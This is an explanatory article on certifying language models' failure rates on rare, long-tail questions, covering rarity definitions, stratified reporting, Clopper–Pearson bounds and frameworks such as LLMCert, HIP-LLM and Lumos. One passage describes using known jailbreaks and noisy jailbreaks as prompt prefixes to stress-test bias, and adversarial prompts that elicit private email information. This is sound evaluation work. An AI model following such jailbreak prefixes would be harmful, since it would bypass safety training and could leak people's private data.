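# Certifying Language Models on Rare Cases Without Large Manual Audits

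## What is the long tail, and why do average scores hide failures in it?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and uses them to answer requests in ordinary language. In such text, a few people, places, languages and subjects fill a great many pages, while far more appear on only a handful. The *long tail* is the many inputs or facts that are each rare, in training data or in use, but together make up a sizeable share of the total.

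*Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) ranked the titles in the film database IMDb by number of votes and divided the ranking into a head, a torso and a tail, each with about a third of all votes. The head contained 767 titles, the torso 4,113, and the tail about 7.5 million, or 99.94% of the database. Each title in the tail adds little to the total, but together they have about as many votes as the top 767.

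A model can do well on average and still fail on much of the long tail. In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) concluded that the field has no standard way to certify competence on the long tail without costly manual audits. Certification would first require a definition of what counts as rare, and researchers do not agree on one.

### Ways of being rare

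The most direct measure is the number of documents in the training data that state the fact. The developers of the largest commercial models seldom publish that data, so researchers often use the popularity of an entity (a person, place or thing with its own database entry) instead, which they estimate from page views, votes or the number of recorded facts. In *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) note that there is no widely accepted definition of a long-tail entity, and they choose their own cut-off. They define the head as the top fifth of entities in a category, which accounts for about four-fifths of the recorded facts. For example, London is in the head, while Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, is in the tail.

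Rarity can also mean rarity in use, which depends on the operational profile (the probability distribution of requests a system receives in a stated use). Outsiders can rarely measure this because, as Sun and colleagues point out, the query logs of the major models and search engines are not public. Badhe and colleagues observe that a fact that is rare on the general web may be foundational in a field such as materials science or contract law. Importance within a field is not strictly a kind of rarity, but it determines which rare cases anyone would pay to check.

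These measures can rank the same cases quite differently. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, searched web documents that a standard quality filter discards, looking for facts on which sources disagree. One of their questions concerns the birth date of Mother Teresa, which one page gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. She is extremely famous, and the second date is obscure all the same. Put that question beside two others that might reach a hypothetical hospital assistant:

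| Question | In training text | Popularity of the entity | In use at the hospital | Importance in medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I move an appointment at this hospital? | Rare | Low | Very common | Low |
| How do doctors treat Wilson's disease, an inherited disorder of copper metabolism? | Fairly common | Middling | Rare | High |
| What second birth date do sources give for Mother Teresa? | Rare | Very high | Almost never | None |

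To report results on rare cases separately, an evaluator must use one or more of these columns to define *strata*, which are subgroups of test cases, such as questions about entities below a set popularity. Frequency alone is not always enough to define them. Badhe and colleagues also sort the tail by subject matter: languages and dialects with little written text, cultures with a small online presence, specialised fields, and events that are either too recent for the training data or too old to be discussed much now.

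### Rare inputs and rare failures

People use the word "rare" for two problems that need different tests. A rare input is a request the model seldom receives, such as a question about an obscure disease, and the model may get it wrong half the time or more. A rare failure is a wrong answer to a common request that the model nearly always gets right, such as adding up an invoice incorrectly once in 100,000 attempts.

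Rare inputs are hard to test because a tester must find the cases and someone who knows the answers. Once the tester has a few hundred cases, a high failure rate shows up quickly. Rare failures are hard to find because a tester can run tens of thousands of easily obtained inputs without seeing one. The two problems can overlap, since a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. Badhe and colleagues note that a model may produce a rare fact correctly in one context and invent an answer after a small change in the prompt. Most of the published evidence, including nearly everything below, concerns rare inputs.

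### What averaging does

Suppose 99% of the requests a model receives are common ones, which it answers correctly 98% of the time, and 1% are rare ones, which it answers correctly 40% of the time. Its average accuracy is 0.99 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.974, or 97.4%, even though the rare requests account for 23% of its wrong answers. If the developer raises accuracy on the rare requests to 90%, the average rises only to 97.9%. Raising accuracy on the common requests from 98% to 98.5% would produce the same gain, so the average alone doesn't show which kind of request improved. On a test of 1,000 questions, half a point is also about one standard error, so the gain could be mistaken for noise.

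*Think Before You Link* (2026) found something similar in experiments on entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right database entry. It compared a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that could reason at length and search for documents with an 8-billion-parameter model that answered without a reasoning phase. The smaller model scored within 0.3% of the larger one over the full test set, but was ahead by 5 to 7% on rare entities.

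Badhe and colleagues take the term *hidden stratification* for this effect from work by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues on medical imaging. A classifier can reach an excellent overall score while consistently missing a rare but aggressive type of cancer. The obvious remedy is to report each stratum separately, which public leaderboards seldom do. A stratum's score can also hide differences within it. GPT-4's score of 19.0% on the tail questions of Sun and colleagues combines 27.3% on general knowledge with 3.9% on academic topics.

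### How far accuracy falls with rarity

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made the classic measurement of how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents. They worked mainly with models whose training text is public, and for each trivia question they counted the training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", those are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of questions with ten thousand.

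Models probably do worse on questions about rare facts because few training documents cover those facts, not because the questions are harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators, who were given the background text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, once on a full corpus and once after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the text. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. This is fairly convincing evidence of a causal link, although the document counts are crude, because only about 60% of the 300 documents the researchers checked by hand contained anything relevant to the question.

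In the study, when fewer than five documents mentioned the subject and answer together, the number of documents that mentioned only one of them no longer correlated with accuracy. Strata based on an entity's fame are therefore a poor guide to accuracy on the rarest facts about it, such as Mother Teresa's second birth date. The study's questions come from a set called TriviaQA and often concern facts with between 100 and 100,000 supporting documents, so the average score mostly reflects accuracy on well-documented facts.

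Later benchmarks measured rarity by popularity instead of document counts. PopQA, the question set in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), uses Wikipedia page views. On its 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%, one with 20 billion scored 16% and the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%, so scale helped very little there. Sun and colleagues wrote 18,171 questions, split equally among head, torso and tail entities, and GPT-4's accuracy was 40.3% on the head, 33.4% on the torso and 19.0% on the tail. When they instead sorted the questions by how common the *relation* was (authorship is common, "sister college of" is rare), accuracy no longer fell consistently with rarity, and ChatGPT did slightly better on the rare relations, so some definitions of rarity predict failure much better than others.

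*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such errors in base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further tuning. The argument concerns facts with no pattern behind them, such as the birthdays of obscure people, where knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next. Some of these facts occur exactly once in the training text. The proportion of such *singletons* is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact of the same kind will be absent from the training text, a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. A base model whose probabilities match its training data will still produce some date for an unseen birthday, and the date will usually be wrong. Its error rate should therefore be at least roughly the singleton rate. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training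 text occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The bound does not carry over directly to a finished product, because later training can teach a model to decline and a search tool can supply the missing fact.

### Scale, reasoning and retrieval in current models

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues fitted a line to accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and found that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to become competitive on them. The strongest models have since improved much more than that line suggested, at least on encyclopedic facts.

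*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a model that gives a wrong answer lacks the fact or has it but fails to produce it. The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could reproduce it when given the passage leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model also answered each of four questions about it correctly in more than half of its gradable attempts. Two of the four questions reversed the subject and object.

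Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth, so scale has nearly closed the gap in storage. But of the facts it had encoded, it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare ones, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Letting the model reason before it answered raised recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones, which shrank the recall gap by roughly two-fifths, from about 21 points to 12.5. Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. Even the facts on its least-viewed pages are therefore still some way from the rarest.

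Pan and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. On their 1,094 questions about disputed facts, the three strongest of 32 models failed to give an acceptable answer only 2.2 to 2.7% of the time. In the Qwen3.5 family, outright failure fell from 81% at 2 billion parameters to 8.5% at 397 billion. Giving *both* accounts of a disputed fact was much harder, and the best model, Kimi K3, did so on 52.4% of questions. Whether giving only one of two disputed dates counts as a failure depends on the use. The low rate of outright failure probably also overstates the models' ability, because a question was kept only if authoritative public sources supported both answers, which favours reasonably well-documented facts.

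A matched comparison isolates the effect of rarity better in principle, though the best example uses older models. In *CoLoTa*, Toroghi, Guo and Sanner (2025) rewrote questions about famous people and places to be about obscure ones. On true-or-false questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 88% to 67%, where guessing would give about 50%. The model still attempted 97% of the rewritten questions. Not all of the drop is due to rarity, because the researchers also added a reasoning step to some of the rewritten questions.

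Rare entities also cause trouble for retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and passes the results to the model so that it can rely less on memory. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, measured how often the first ten retrieved passages contained the answer to a PopQA question. NV-Embed, which matches texts by meaning, succeeded on 89.9% of questions about frequent entities but only 55.0% of those about the rarest. On the rarest, BM25, an older method that matches keywords, reached 62.6%, and a retriever that the researchers trained on synthetic questions about rare entities reached 74.5%, which still left about a quarter of these questions without a passage containing the answer.

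Reasoning and retrieval seem to work best together. In the experiments of *Think Before You Link*, reasoning without retrieval made no significant difference on any set of rare entities. The apparent conflict with the Gemini result is probably due to model size. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not encoded. Small models encode far fewer facts. In the Gemma 3 family, the 1-billion-parameter version had failed to encode 85% of the facts, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Reasoning therefore has less to recover in a small model, so the model needs retrieved documents.

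In medicine, where a failure on a rare case can do serious harm, the evidence is thinner. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find mentions of rare diseases in the hospital records of 1,000 patients, then had four medical students check them. That left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses. Each tested model received a patient's symptoms and findings, about 128 on average, and named the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, put the right disease first in 20.3% of cases and somewhere in its ten in 40.1%. Those scores are poor, but all five models were open and none was at the frontier. The study also has no matching set of common diseases, so it cannot show how much of the poor performance is due to rarity.

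Other medical results vary with the set-up. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025), GPT-4o placed the right disease among its first five suggestions in 56.8% of simulated conversations with patients. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes early attempts in this area as mixed and often contradictory. This evidence does not justify applying the encouraging Wikipedia figures to rare diseases, or assuming that the MIMIC-RD figures still hold for the best current models.

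### The missing certificate

Badhe and colleagues give several reasons why better benchmarks have not solved the problem. The field has no stable working definition of long-tail knowledge, and web frequency counts miss what matters within a profession. Aggregate scores combine different kinds of failure into one number. Fixed test sets leak into training data as models grow, so a good score may reflect memorisation. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt, especially for rare knowledge. Human experts could avoid some of these problems, but only people who already have the rare knowledge can check it, and there are few of them for any given rare topic.

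This diagnosis is persuasive. Badhe and colleagues claim only in passing, at the end of a short discussion of benchmarks, that no standard method of certification exists, and they leave open what certification would involve. They recommend testing that separates results by frequency, by importance to a field or by whose knowledge is at stake. That would expose the failures an average conceals, but a table of scores by stratum still falls short of a guarantee.

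A benchmark score is the share of questions in a particular test set that a model answers acceptably. In a manual audit, people with relevant expertise choose the cases, grade the answers, or both. A model's failure rate is the probability that it gives an unacceptable answer to a request drawn from a stated distribution. A certificate is a statement that a named model version's failure rate is below a bound, at a stated confidence level.

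## What would a certificate state, and how do existing methods produce one?

A failure rate depends on the set of requests, the model version and the definition of failure, so a certificate has to specify all three before testing begins. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, drew up a record of this kind for a customer-support chatbot. The table below adapts that record to a rare stratum. The hospital assistant and all the numbers are hypothetical.

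| Part | Specimen for a rare stratum |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Assistant version 3.2, with a fixed system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), fixed sampling settings and the document index of 1 September 2026 |
| Stratum and operational profile | Doctors' questions about treating diseases that affect fewer than 1 person in 2,000, in the same proportions as in a hospital group's query log for the past year |
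| One trial | One question in a new conversation, with the assistant's full answer |
| Failure | The answer recommends a treatment that the current guideline rules out, omits the guideline's first choice, or declines to help |
| Oracle | Two specialists grade each answer against the guideline, and a third settles disagreements |
| Evidence | 300 random questions from the log, with 6 failures |
| Bound and confidence | The failure rate is below 4%, at 95% confidence |
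| Conditions of validity | Until 1 March 2027, unless the model, settings, documents, guideline or mix of questions changes first |

A model's name is not enough to identify the tested system. Zhao counts the weights, system prompt, sampling settings, retrieval, filters, caching and routing as parts of that system, since changing any of them can change the answers. The unit of a trial also matters, because a claim about single answers does not apply to whole conversations. Settling one billing dispute with Zhao's chatbot may take several turns, and the assessor must decide in advance how to score a conversation that the customer abandons halfway.

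The definition of failure has to include a rule for refusals. Zhao cites a comparison of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models by Zhou and colleagues, in which models given extra training to follow instructions were correct more often, but also declined fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often. Counting refusals as failures would show an improvement there, while excusing them might show the opposite. The oracle needs its own entry because graders make mistakes, so recorded failures may differ from real ones.

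In the specimen, the 4% bound is a claim about the assistant, and the 95% confidence level describes the strength of the evidence for that claim. In Zhao's chatbot example, the operator will accept the chatbot only if the upper 95% confidence bound on serious failures is below 2.5%. The test gives an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%, so the operator does not accept it. The true rate may still be under 2.5%, but the evidence is too weak to support that claim.

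### Operational profiles

Following older work on software reliability, one can write the failure rate as a weighted sum over all possible requests:

failure rate = Σ P(x) × f(x)

Here P(x) is the probability, under the operational profile, that the next request is x, and f(x) is the probability that the model's answer to x is a failure. Because the failure rate depends on P, the same model can fail at different rates for different users. Suppose the hospital assistant fails on 0.1% of questions about appointments, 2% of questions about common diseases and 20% of questions about rare ones. At a reception desk where these subjects make up 90%, 9% and 1% of questions, the failure rate is 0.47%. At a genetics clinic where they make up 20%, 20% and 60%, it is 12.4%.

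### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Zhao separates two purposes of testing. *Debug testing* is meant to find failures so that developers can fix their causes, and it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. *Acceptance testing* treats the system as if it were already in use, to check whether the evidence supports a stated limit on its failure rate. Zhao compares debug testing to driving practice, in which an instructor repeats the manoeuvres the learner finds difficult, and acceptance testing to a driving test, in which an examiner follows a set protocol.

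The classic illustration is E. N. Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao summarises. About a third of the faults Adams examined each caused a failure, on average, only once in roughly 5,000 years. Removing 100 of these faults lowers the failure rate by 100/5,000, or 0.02 failures a year. Removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much. So a program with many faults can be more reliable than one with few.

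For the same reason, a list of a language model's failures reveals little about its failure rate. A tester who reports 40 wrong answers about rare diseases may have asked 50 questions or 50,000. Even 40 failures in 50 questions doesn't estimate the failure rate in use if the tester picked the questions the model seemed most likely to get wrong. Importance sampling can correct for that choice, but only if the tester knows how much more often each kind of case came up in the test than it does in use. Many benchmarks have the same problem, since their designers chose difficult questions to expose weaknesses.

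Acceptance testing can miss rare cases. If one request in 1,000 concerns a rare disease, 300 random requests from the whole profile will include no such question about 74% of the time. A model can also meet a 4% bound on the whole profile and still fail every request in a stratum that makes up 1% of use. The specimen avoids both problems by limiting its claim to rare-disease questions. The assessor chooses that stratum deliberately but draws questions from it at random, so the 4% bound applies to the stratum itself.

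### HIP-LLM and results weighted by use

A certificate for a mixed use has to combine results from several strata. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a method for this called HIP-LLM, which they present in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure. This measure is demanding, because a model that succeeds on 98% of tasks, independently each time, has only a 13% chance of completing 100 in a row.

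HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains and each domain into sub-domains. It is Bayesian, so the assessor starts with a prior (a probability distribution of beliefs about the success rates before testing) and updates it with the test results. Experts rarely agree on a single prior, so HIP-LLM accepts a range of priors and produces a range of answers. It then averages the sub-domain success rates, with weights from the operational profile.

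The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two sets of coding problems and two sets of reading-comprehension questions, BoolQ and RACE-H. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on BoolQ and 55.2% on RACE-H, while Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0% and 84.0%. They then varied the assumed share of RACE-H questions from 10% to 90%. If the scores are weighted by these shares, GPT-4o's success rate falls from 87% to 59% as the RACE-H share rises, while Sonnet 4.5's falls only from 89% to 85%.

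The effect of the weights is arithmetic and does not depend on these particular models. But GPT-4o's 55.2% is doubtful, because the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0% on the same questions and the paper's discussion of RACE-H ranks GPT-4o second of the four, which contradicts its table of scores. The researchers used the sizes of the benchmark datasets as the operational profile instead of measuring actual use, and they acknowledge that obtaining a real profile is a separate, unsolved task for language models.

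HIP-LLM also shares evidence between the sub-domains of a domain, so results from well-tested sub-domains help stabilize the estimates for those with few tests. This could overstate the success rate on rare strata. Suppose the evidence from a domain suggests a success rate of 90%, with a weight equal to 50 observations, and the model then answers only 4 of 10 rare questions correctly. If the 90% and its weight are held fixed, the combined estimate for the rare questions is (4 + 45)/(10 + 50), or 82%. The full method would also revise both values using the ten answers, which would reduce the effect. But accuracy usually falls with rarity, so common questions are poor evidence about rare ones, and a certificate for a rare stratum should rely mainly on tests from that stratum.

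### Statistical certification, step by step

Earlier research on verifying neural networks often tried to prove that a property holds for every input in some region. Those methods need access to the network's internal parameters and do not scale to large language models. A proof for all inputs is also unattainable when a determined tester can nearly always find one that fails. A group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has instead developed certificates that bound a probability and require only the ability to prompt the model. The procedure has four steps.

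1. Specify a probability distribution over prompts, usually by writing a program that generates them at random.
2. Draw a fixed number of prompts independently and send each one to the model.
3. Grade every answer as a success or a failure.
4. Compute a Clopper–Pearson interval from the number of trials and the number of successes.

Independence is easy to violate in the second step. A set of 300 questions about 20 diseases contains less information than 300 questions about 300 diseases, because a model that is wrong about a disease once is likely to be wrong about it again. Treating answers about the same disease as independent would make the interval too narrow.

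The specimen certificate can serve as an example of the fourth step. The assistant failed 6 times in 300 trials, an observed rate of 2%, and the assessor wants the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with so few failures. If the true rate were 3%, a test of this size would produce six or fewer failures about 20% of the time. At 5%, it would do so only 0.7% of the time. The upper bound is the rate p at which the probability is exactly 5%:

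Σ (i = 0 to 6) C(300, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁻ⁱ = 0.05

C(300, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 300 trials fail. The solution is p = 3.9%, just under the 4% limit. A seventh failure would have raised the bound to 4.3%, and the assistant would not have been certified.

The Illinois group reports two-sided intervals, which allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. For the same results, the two-sided interval for the failure rate runs from 0.7% to 4.3%. With either kind of interval, 95% confidence means that if assessors repeated the whole test many times, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The group checked this by simulating 1,000 intervals at each of ten true success rates, and the share that contained the true rate was almost always above 95%.

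### LLMCert-C and reading comprehension

*Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) applied the procedure to questions about a text included in the prompt. Its framework, LLMCert-C, also appeared in a peer-reviewed version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026).

LLMCert-C generates its questions from a knowledge graph, a database in which entities are points and the relations between them are labelled links. A program picks a random path through the graph and turns it into a question. For example, a path from the television character Chandler Bing to the actor who played him, and then to the actor's birth date, becomes a question about when the actor was born. The prompt includes several possible answers and a passage about each entity on the path. The graph contains the right answer, so a program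 can grade the response by matching text, and nobody has to read it. In the harder version, the program shuffles the passages and adds *distractors*, passages about entities with a similar relation to something on the path.

The researchers built 50 distributions from Wikidata5m, a general-knowledge graph, and nine from PrimeKG, a medical graph with about 17,000 diseases. Each Wikidata5m distribution starts from a single entity and follows paths of up to five entities. Each PrimeKG distribution uses a fixed pattern, such as "Which drug treats disease B but is contraindicated for disease A?". Every certificate used 250 prompts and a 95% confidence level, and took 10 to 20 minutes to compute. The table gives average lower and upper bounds on the probability of a correct answer for five of the models.

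| Model | Wikidata5m, plain | Wikidata5m, distractors | PrimeKG, plain | PrimeKG, distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80–89% | 64–75% | 97–100% | 92–98% |
| GPT-4o | 80–89% | 62–74% | 97–100% | 85–95% |
| Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | 54–66% | 33–45% | 93–98% | 75–85% |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion) | 50–63% | 33–45% | 91–97% | 84–92% |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 30–41% | 22–33% | 43–56% | 39–52% |

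These models are now old, so the table illustrates the method better than it shows current performance. Larger models did better, and distractors hurt every model. On an ordinary fixed test set without distractors, Phi-3 and the larger Llama scored 98% and 97% on the medical questions. With distractors, the larger Llama was ahead on average, and the intervals barely overlapped.

Such comparisons only partly support Chaudhary and colleagues' argument that fixed benchmarks inflate performance. Their fixed questions had no distractors, so much of the gap reflects easier questions rather than the lack of a confidence interval. Gemini's 87% on the fixed Wikidata5m questions is well within its interval for plain prompts. The figures in the table are also averages over 50 or nine distributions. An average lower bound of 80% does not guarantee 80% on any particular distribution, and a model could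 do much worse on questions about a particular entity.

### LLMCert-B and bias

*Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same statistics to bias, a property with no reference answer. Its framework, LLMCert-B, gives a model prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as a man or a woman in the same profession, and a program compares the answers for bias. The random element is a prefix on each prompt, which can be a string of random tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks (texts that get round a model's safety training), or a jailbreak with random noise added to its internal numerical representation. The last kind works only on open models.

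The researchers took 250 prompts about professions from the BOLD dataset and 48 about racial stereotypes from the Decoding Trust dataset. They computed a separate certificate for each prompt and each kind of opening text, each using 50 samples at 95% confidence. Vicuna-7B, a small open model, gave unbiased answers to 99.9% of the BOLD prompts with no added text. With added text, its average bounds were 93–100% for random tokens, 90–99% for mixed jailbreaks and 73–89% for noisy jailbreaks. The researchers found no consistent relation between model size and fairness.

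The sample size and, more seriously, the oracle limit how much these certificates can establish. With 50 samples, even a perfect result gives a two-sided interval of 93–100%, so no model could earn a lower bound above 93%. The oracle, the BOLD bias detector, agreed with human raters in 76% of cases in a study. The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated as if every verdict were correct, so it bounds how often the detector finds no bias, which may differ noticeably from how often a person would find none.

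### Lumos and BEAVER

Each of these frameworks needed its own code to generate prompts. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents the Illinois group's programming language for this purpose. The user supplies a graph of entities or situations, assigns weights to its parts, and writes templates that turn a random piece of the graph into a prompt. The language generates independent samples and passes the graded results to a certification method such as Clopper–Pearson. A short program can express the earlier certificates as well as new ones for images or long conversations, and the researchers report that current language models can write such programs without being shown examples.

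One of their new certificates covers driving advice from camera images. In scenes with a right turn in the rain, the vision model Qwen-VL gave safe responses with a probability of at most 10%. This result is useful because an average over all driving scenes could easily have hidden it. It also shows that a certificate can establish a high failure rate as firmly as a low one.

Most certificates of this type involve two sources of chance: which prompt comes up and which answer the model gives. BEAVER, a verifier by Suresh and colleagues that Chaudhary and colleagues combined with Lumos, removes the second. It works on one prompt at a time, and its bounds are deterministic, meaning they hold with certainty rather than at some level of confidence. This is possible because a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Suppose the answers known to reveal a private email address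 have a total probability of 20%, those known not to reveal one have 70%, and the remaining 10% is unexamined. The chance of a leak on that prompt is then between 20% and 30%.

A bound for one prompt doesn't apply to other prompts, so Lumos still has to sample prompts. Using both methods, the researchers found with 95% confidence that the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under an adversarial distribution of prompts.

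Deterministic bounds could in principle suit a very small stratum. For a stratum of 40 known prompts, a verifier could check all 40, which would leave no sampling error. But the verifier would need the model's output probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide, and a definition of failure that a program can check. A program can easily detect an email address in an answer, but deciding whether the answer follows a treatment guideline usually takes a specialist.

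### A guarantee for one distribution

The central weakness of statistical certification is that it covers only the distribution that someone specified. In the LLMCert-C results, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average intervals on Wikidata5m with and without distractors do not overlap, although the graph and the type of question were the same. An operator who relied on the certificate without distractors for a search tool that returns irrelevant passages would badly overestimate the tool's accuracy.

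Much smaller changes can also matter. Zhao cites a study by Sclar and colleagues in which changing the format of a prompt without changing its meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. A certificate based on one neat template may therefore not apply when a doctor words the same questions hurriedly. Zhao recommends a separate model of how users phrase each request, with frequencies taken from real use, but this requires more data about a stratum where data is already scarce.

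If an assessor can limit the share of real use that falls outside the specified distribution, the certificate still implies a weaker limit on the overall failure rate. Suppose the 4% bound holds for 95% of the questions that doctors ask about rare diseases, and the other 5% are of kinds that the test never covered. In the worst case, the assistant fails on all of those, and the overall failure rate is 0.95 × 4% + 5%, or 8.8%. That is more than double the certified figure but still informative. If half of the questions were of untested kinds, the worst-case rate would be 52%, and the certificate would be of little use.

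Chaudhary and colleagues reply that the distributions in LLMCert-C are only demonstrations and that users can substitute their own. This is correct mathematically, because the Clopper–Pearson calculation is the same wherever the questions come from. But it leaves the user to choose the distribution, which is the hardest part of the job. Zhao suggests that assessors who do not know the operational profile should work with a range of plausible ones, and should sometimes conclude that the evidence does not support the claim. That seems the right policy, although Zhao presents the whole scheme as a research agenda that nobody has yet validated.

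### Do any of these certificates isolate rare cases?

None of the published certificates described here covers a stratum defined by rarity. HIP-LLM divides questions by type of task, and LLMCert-B divides them by profession, stereotype and demographic group. Lumos's rainy right turns come closest because they isolate a particular situation, but the researchers did not choose them because they were rare.

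LLMCert-C, by contrast, favours well-documented entities, even if some paths lead from them to obscure ones. Its 50 starting points in Wikidata5m came from the 2,000 entities with the most outgoing links, or from entities with more than 2,000 others within a few steps. The researchers wanted each starting point to yield too many questions to list, since otherwise there would be no need for sampling. They also deleted every relation for which they found no supporting sentence in the text, which probably removed more of the thinly documented facts than the famous ones.

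The medical graph must include many rare diseases, but the nine patterns do not separate them from common ones. Even if they did, a high score on rare diseases would show only that the model can read about them, because the prompt contains the information needed for the answer. Reading is a relevant skill for an assistant that searches documents before it answers, but the search must first find the right passage, which Zhang and colleagues found is harder for rare entities.

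Existing tools could probably produce a certificate for a rare stratum with modest changes. A single obscure entity has too few relations to build a distribution from, but LLMCert-C's medical patterns hold the relation fixed and vary the entities. An assessor could restrict such a pattern to diseases below a set prevalence. Leaving the supporting passages out of the prompt would then test the model's knowledge instead of its reading. Lumos already lets users give some parts of a graph more weight than others.

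The harder requirement is a graph that contains the rare facts and records them correctly. Chaudhary and colleagues describe building a field-specific graph as a "one-time effort" and say that human supervision remains essential. For a rare stratum, much of the expert labour would shift to building the graph, because someone who knows the subject has to supply or check each obscure fact before a program can grade answers against it.

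## How many test cases does a guarantee on rare cases need?

Each obscure fact takes expert labour, so the number of test cases largely determines the cost of a certificate. That number depends on the confidence level and the failure rate the assessor wants to rule out, and it rises steeply when one certificate covers many strata.

### The zero-failure rule

The smallest possible test is one the model passes without a single failure. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the model succeeds on all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials cleanly, so 100 clean trials are weak evidence that the rate is below 1%. At 95% confidence, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of passing. With δ for that chance, the condition is

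(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative. For δ = 0.05 and a small p, the answer is close to 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials at 95% confidence | Clean trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 74 | 113 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% requires only about 50% more trials, but dividing the limit by ten requires ten times as many.

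The rule protects users from bad models but often rejects good ones. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, still has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. On rare facts, current models often fail far more than such limits allow. Even the best model in Pan and colleagues' test of disputed facts failed outright on 2.2% of questions, and a model with that failure rate has about a 0.1% chance of answering 299 questions without a failure. For many rare strata, the strictest limit an assessor can hope to certify is therefore a few per cent, which requires only a few hundred cases.

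### What one failure does to the bound

If the model fails once in the 2,995 trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from just under 0.1% to 0.16%. A test that allows one failure and still supports the 0.1% limit needs about 4,740 trials, and one that allows five needs about 10,510. The longer tests are less likely to reject a good model. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05% passes the zero-failure test 22% of the time and the five-failure test 57% of the time.

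The assessor has to choose in advance how many failures to allow, because extending the test after a failure gives the model a second chance to pass. If the assessor plans for 2,995 clean trials but, after one failure, extends the test to 4,740 trials and applies the one-failure rule, a model with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has about a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

### Finding enough rare cases

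The formula counts only trials from the stratum. If a stratum makes up 0.1% of traffic, an assessor who needs 2,995 of its cases must randomly sample about three million requests from all traffic and pick out the relevant ones. Sampling the stratum directly, as in the specimen certificate, avoids this, but the search that finds its cases in the query log must not favour easy ones. A keyword search finds questions that name the disease but misses the probably harder ones in which doctors only describe the symptoms.

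Some strata do not contain 2,995 different cases. If a stratum has only 500 facts, and the model always gives the same answer to the same question, correct answers to 225 different, randomly chosen questions rule out five or more errors (1%) at 95% confidence. With an unlimited supply of cases, the same 1% limit would require 299 correct answers.

Rewording the same questions is a poor way to get a large number of test cases. Suppose a test has 300 facts with ten wordings each, and the model either knows a fact under every wording or under none. The 3,000 correct answers provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, so they support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, not 0.1%. A real model's answers to different wordings fall between that extreme and full independence.

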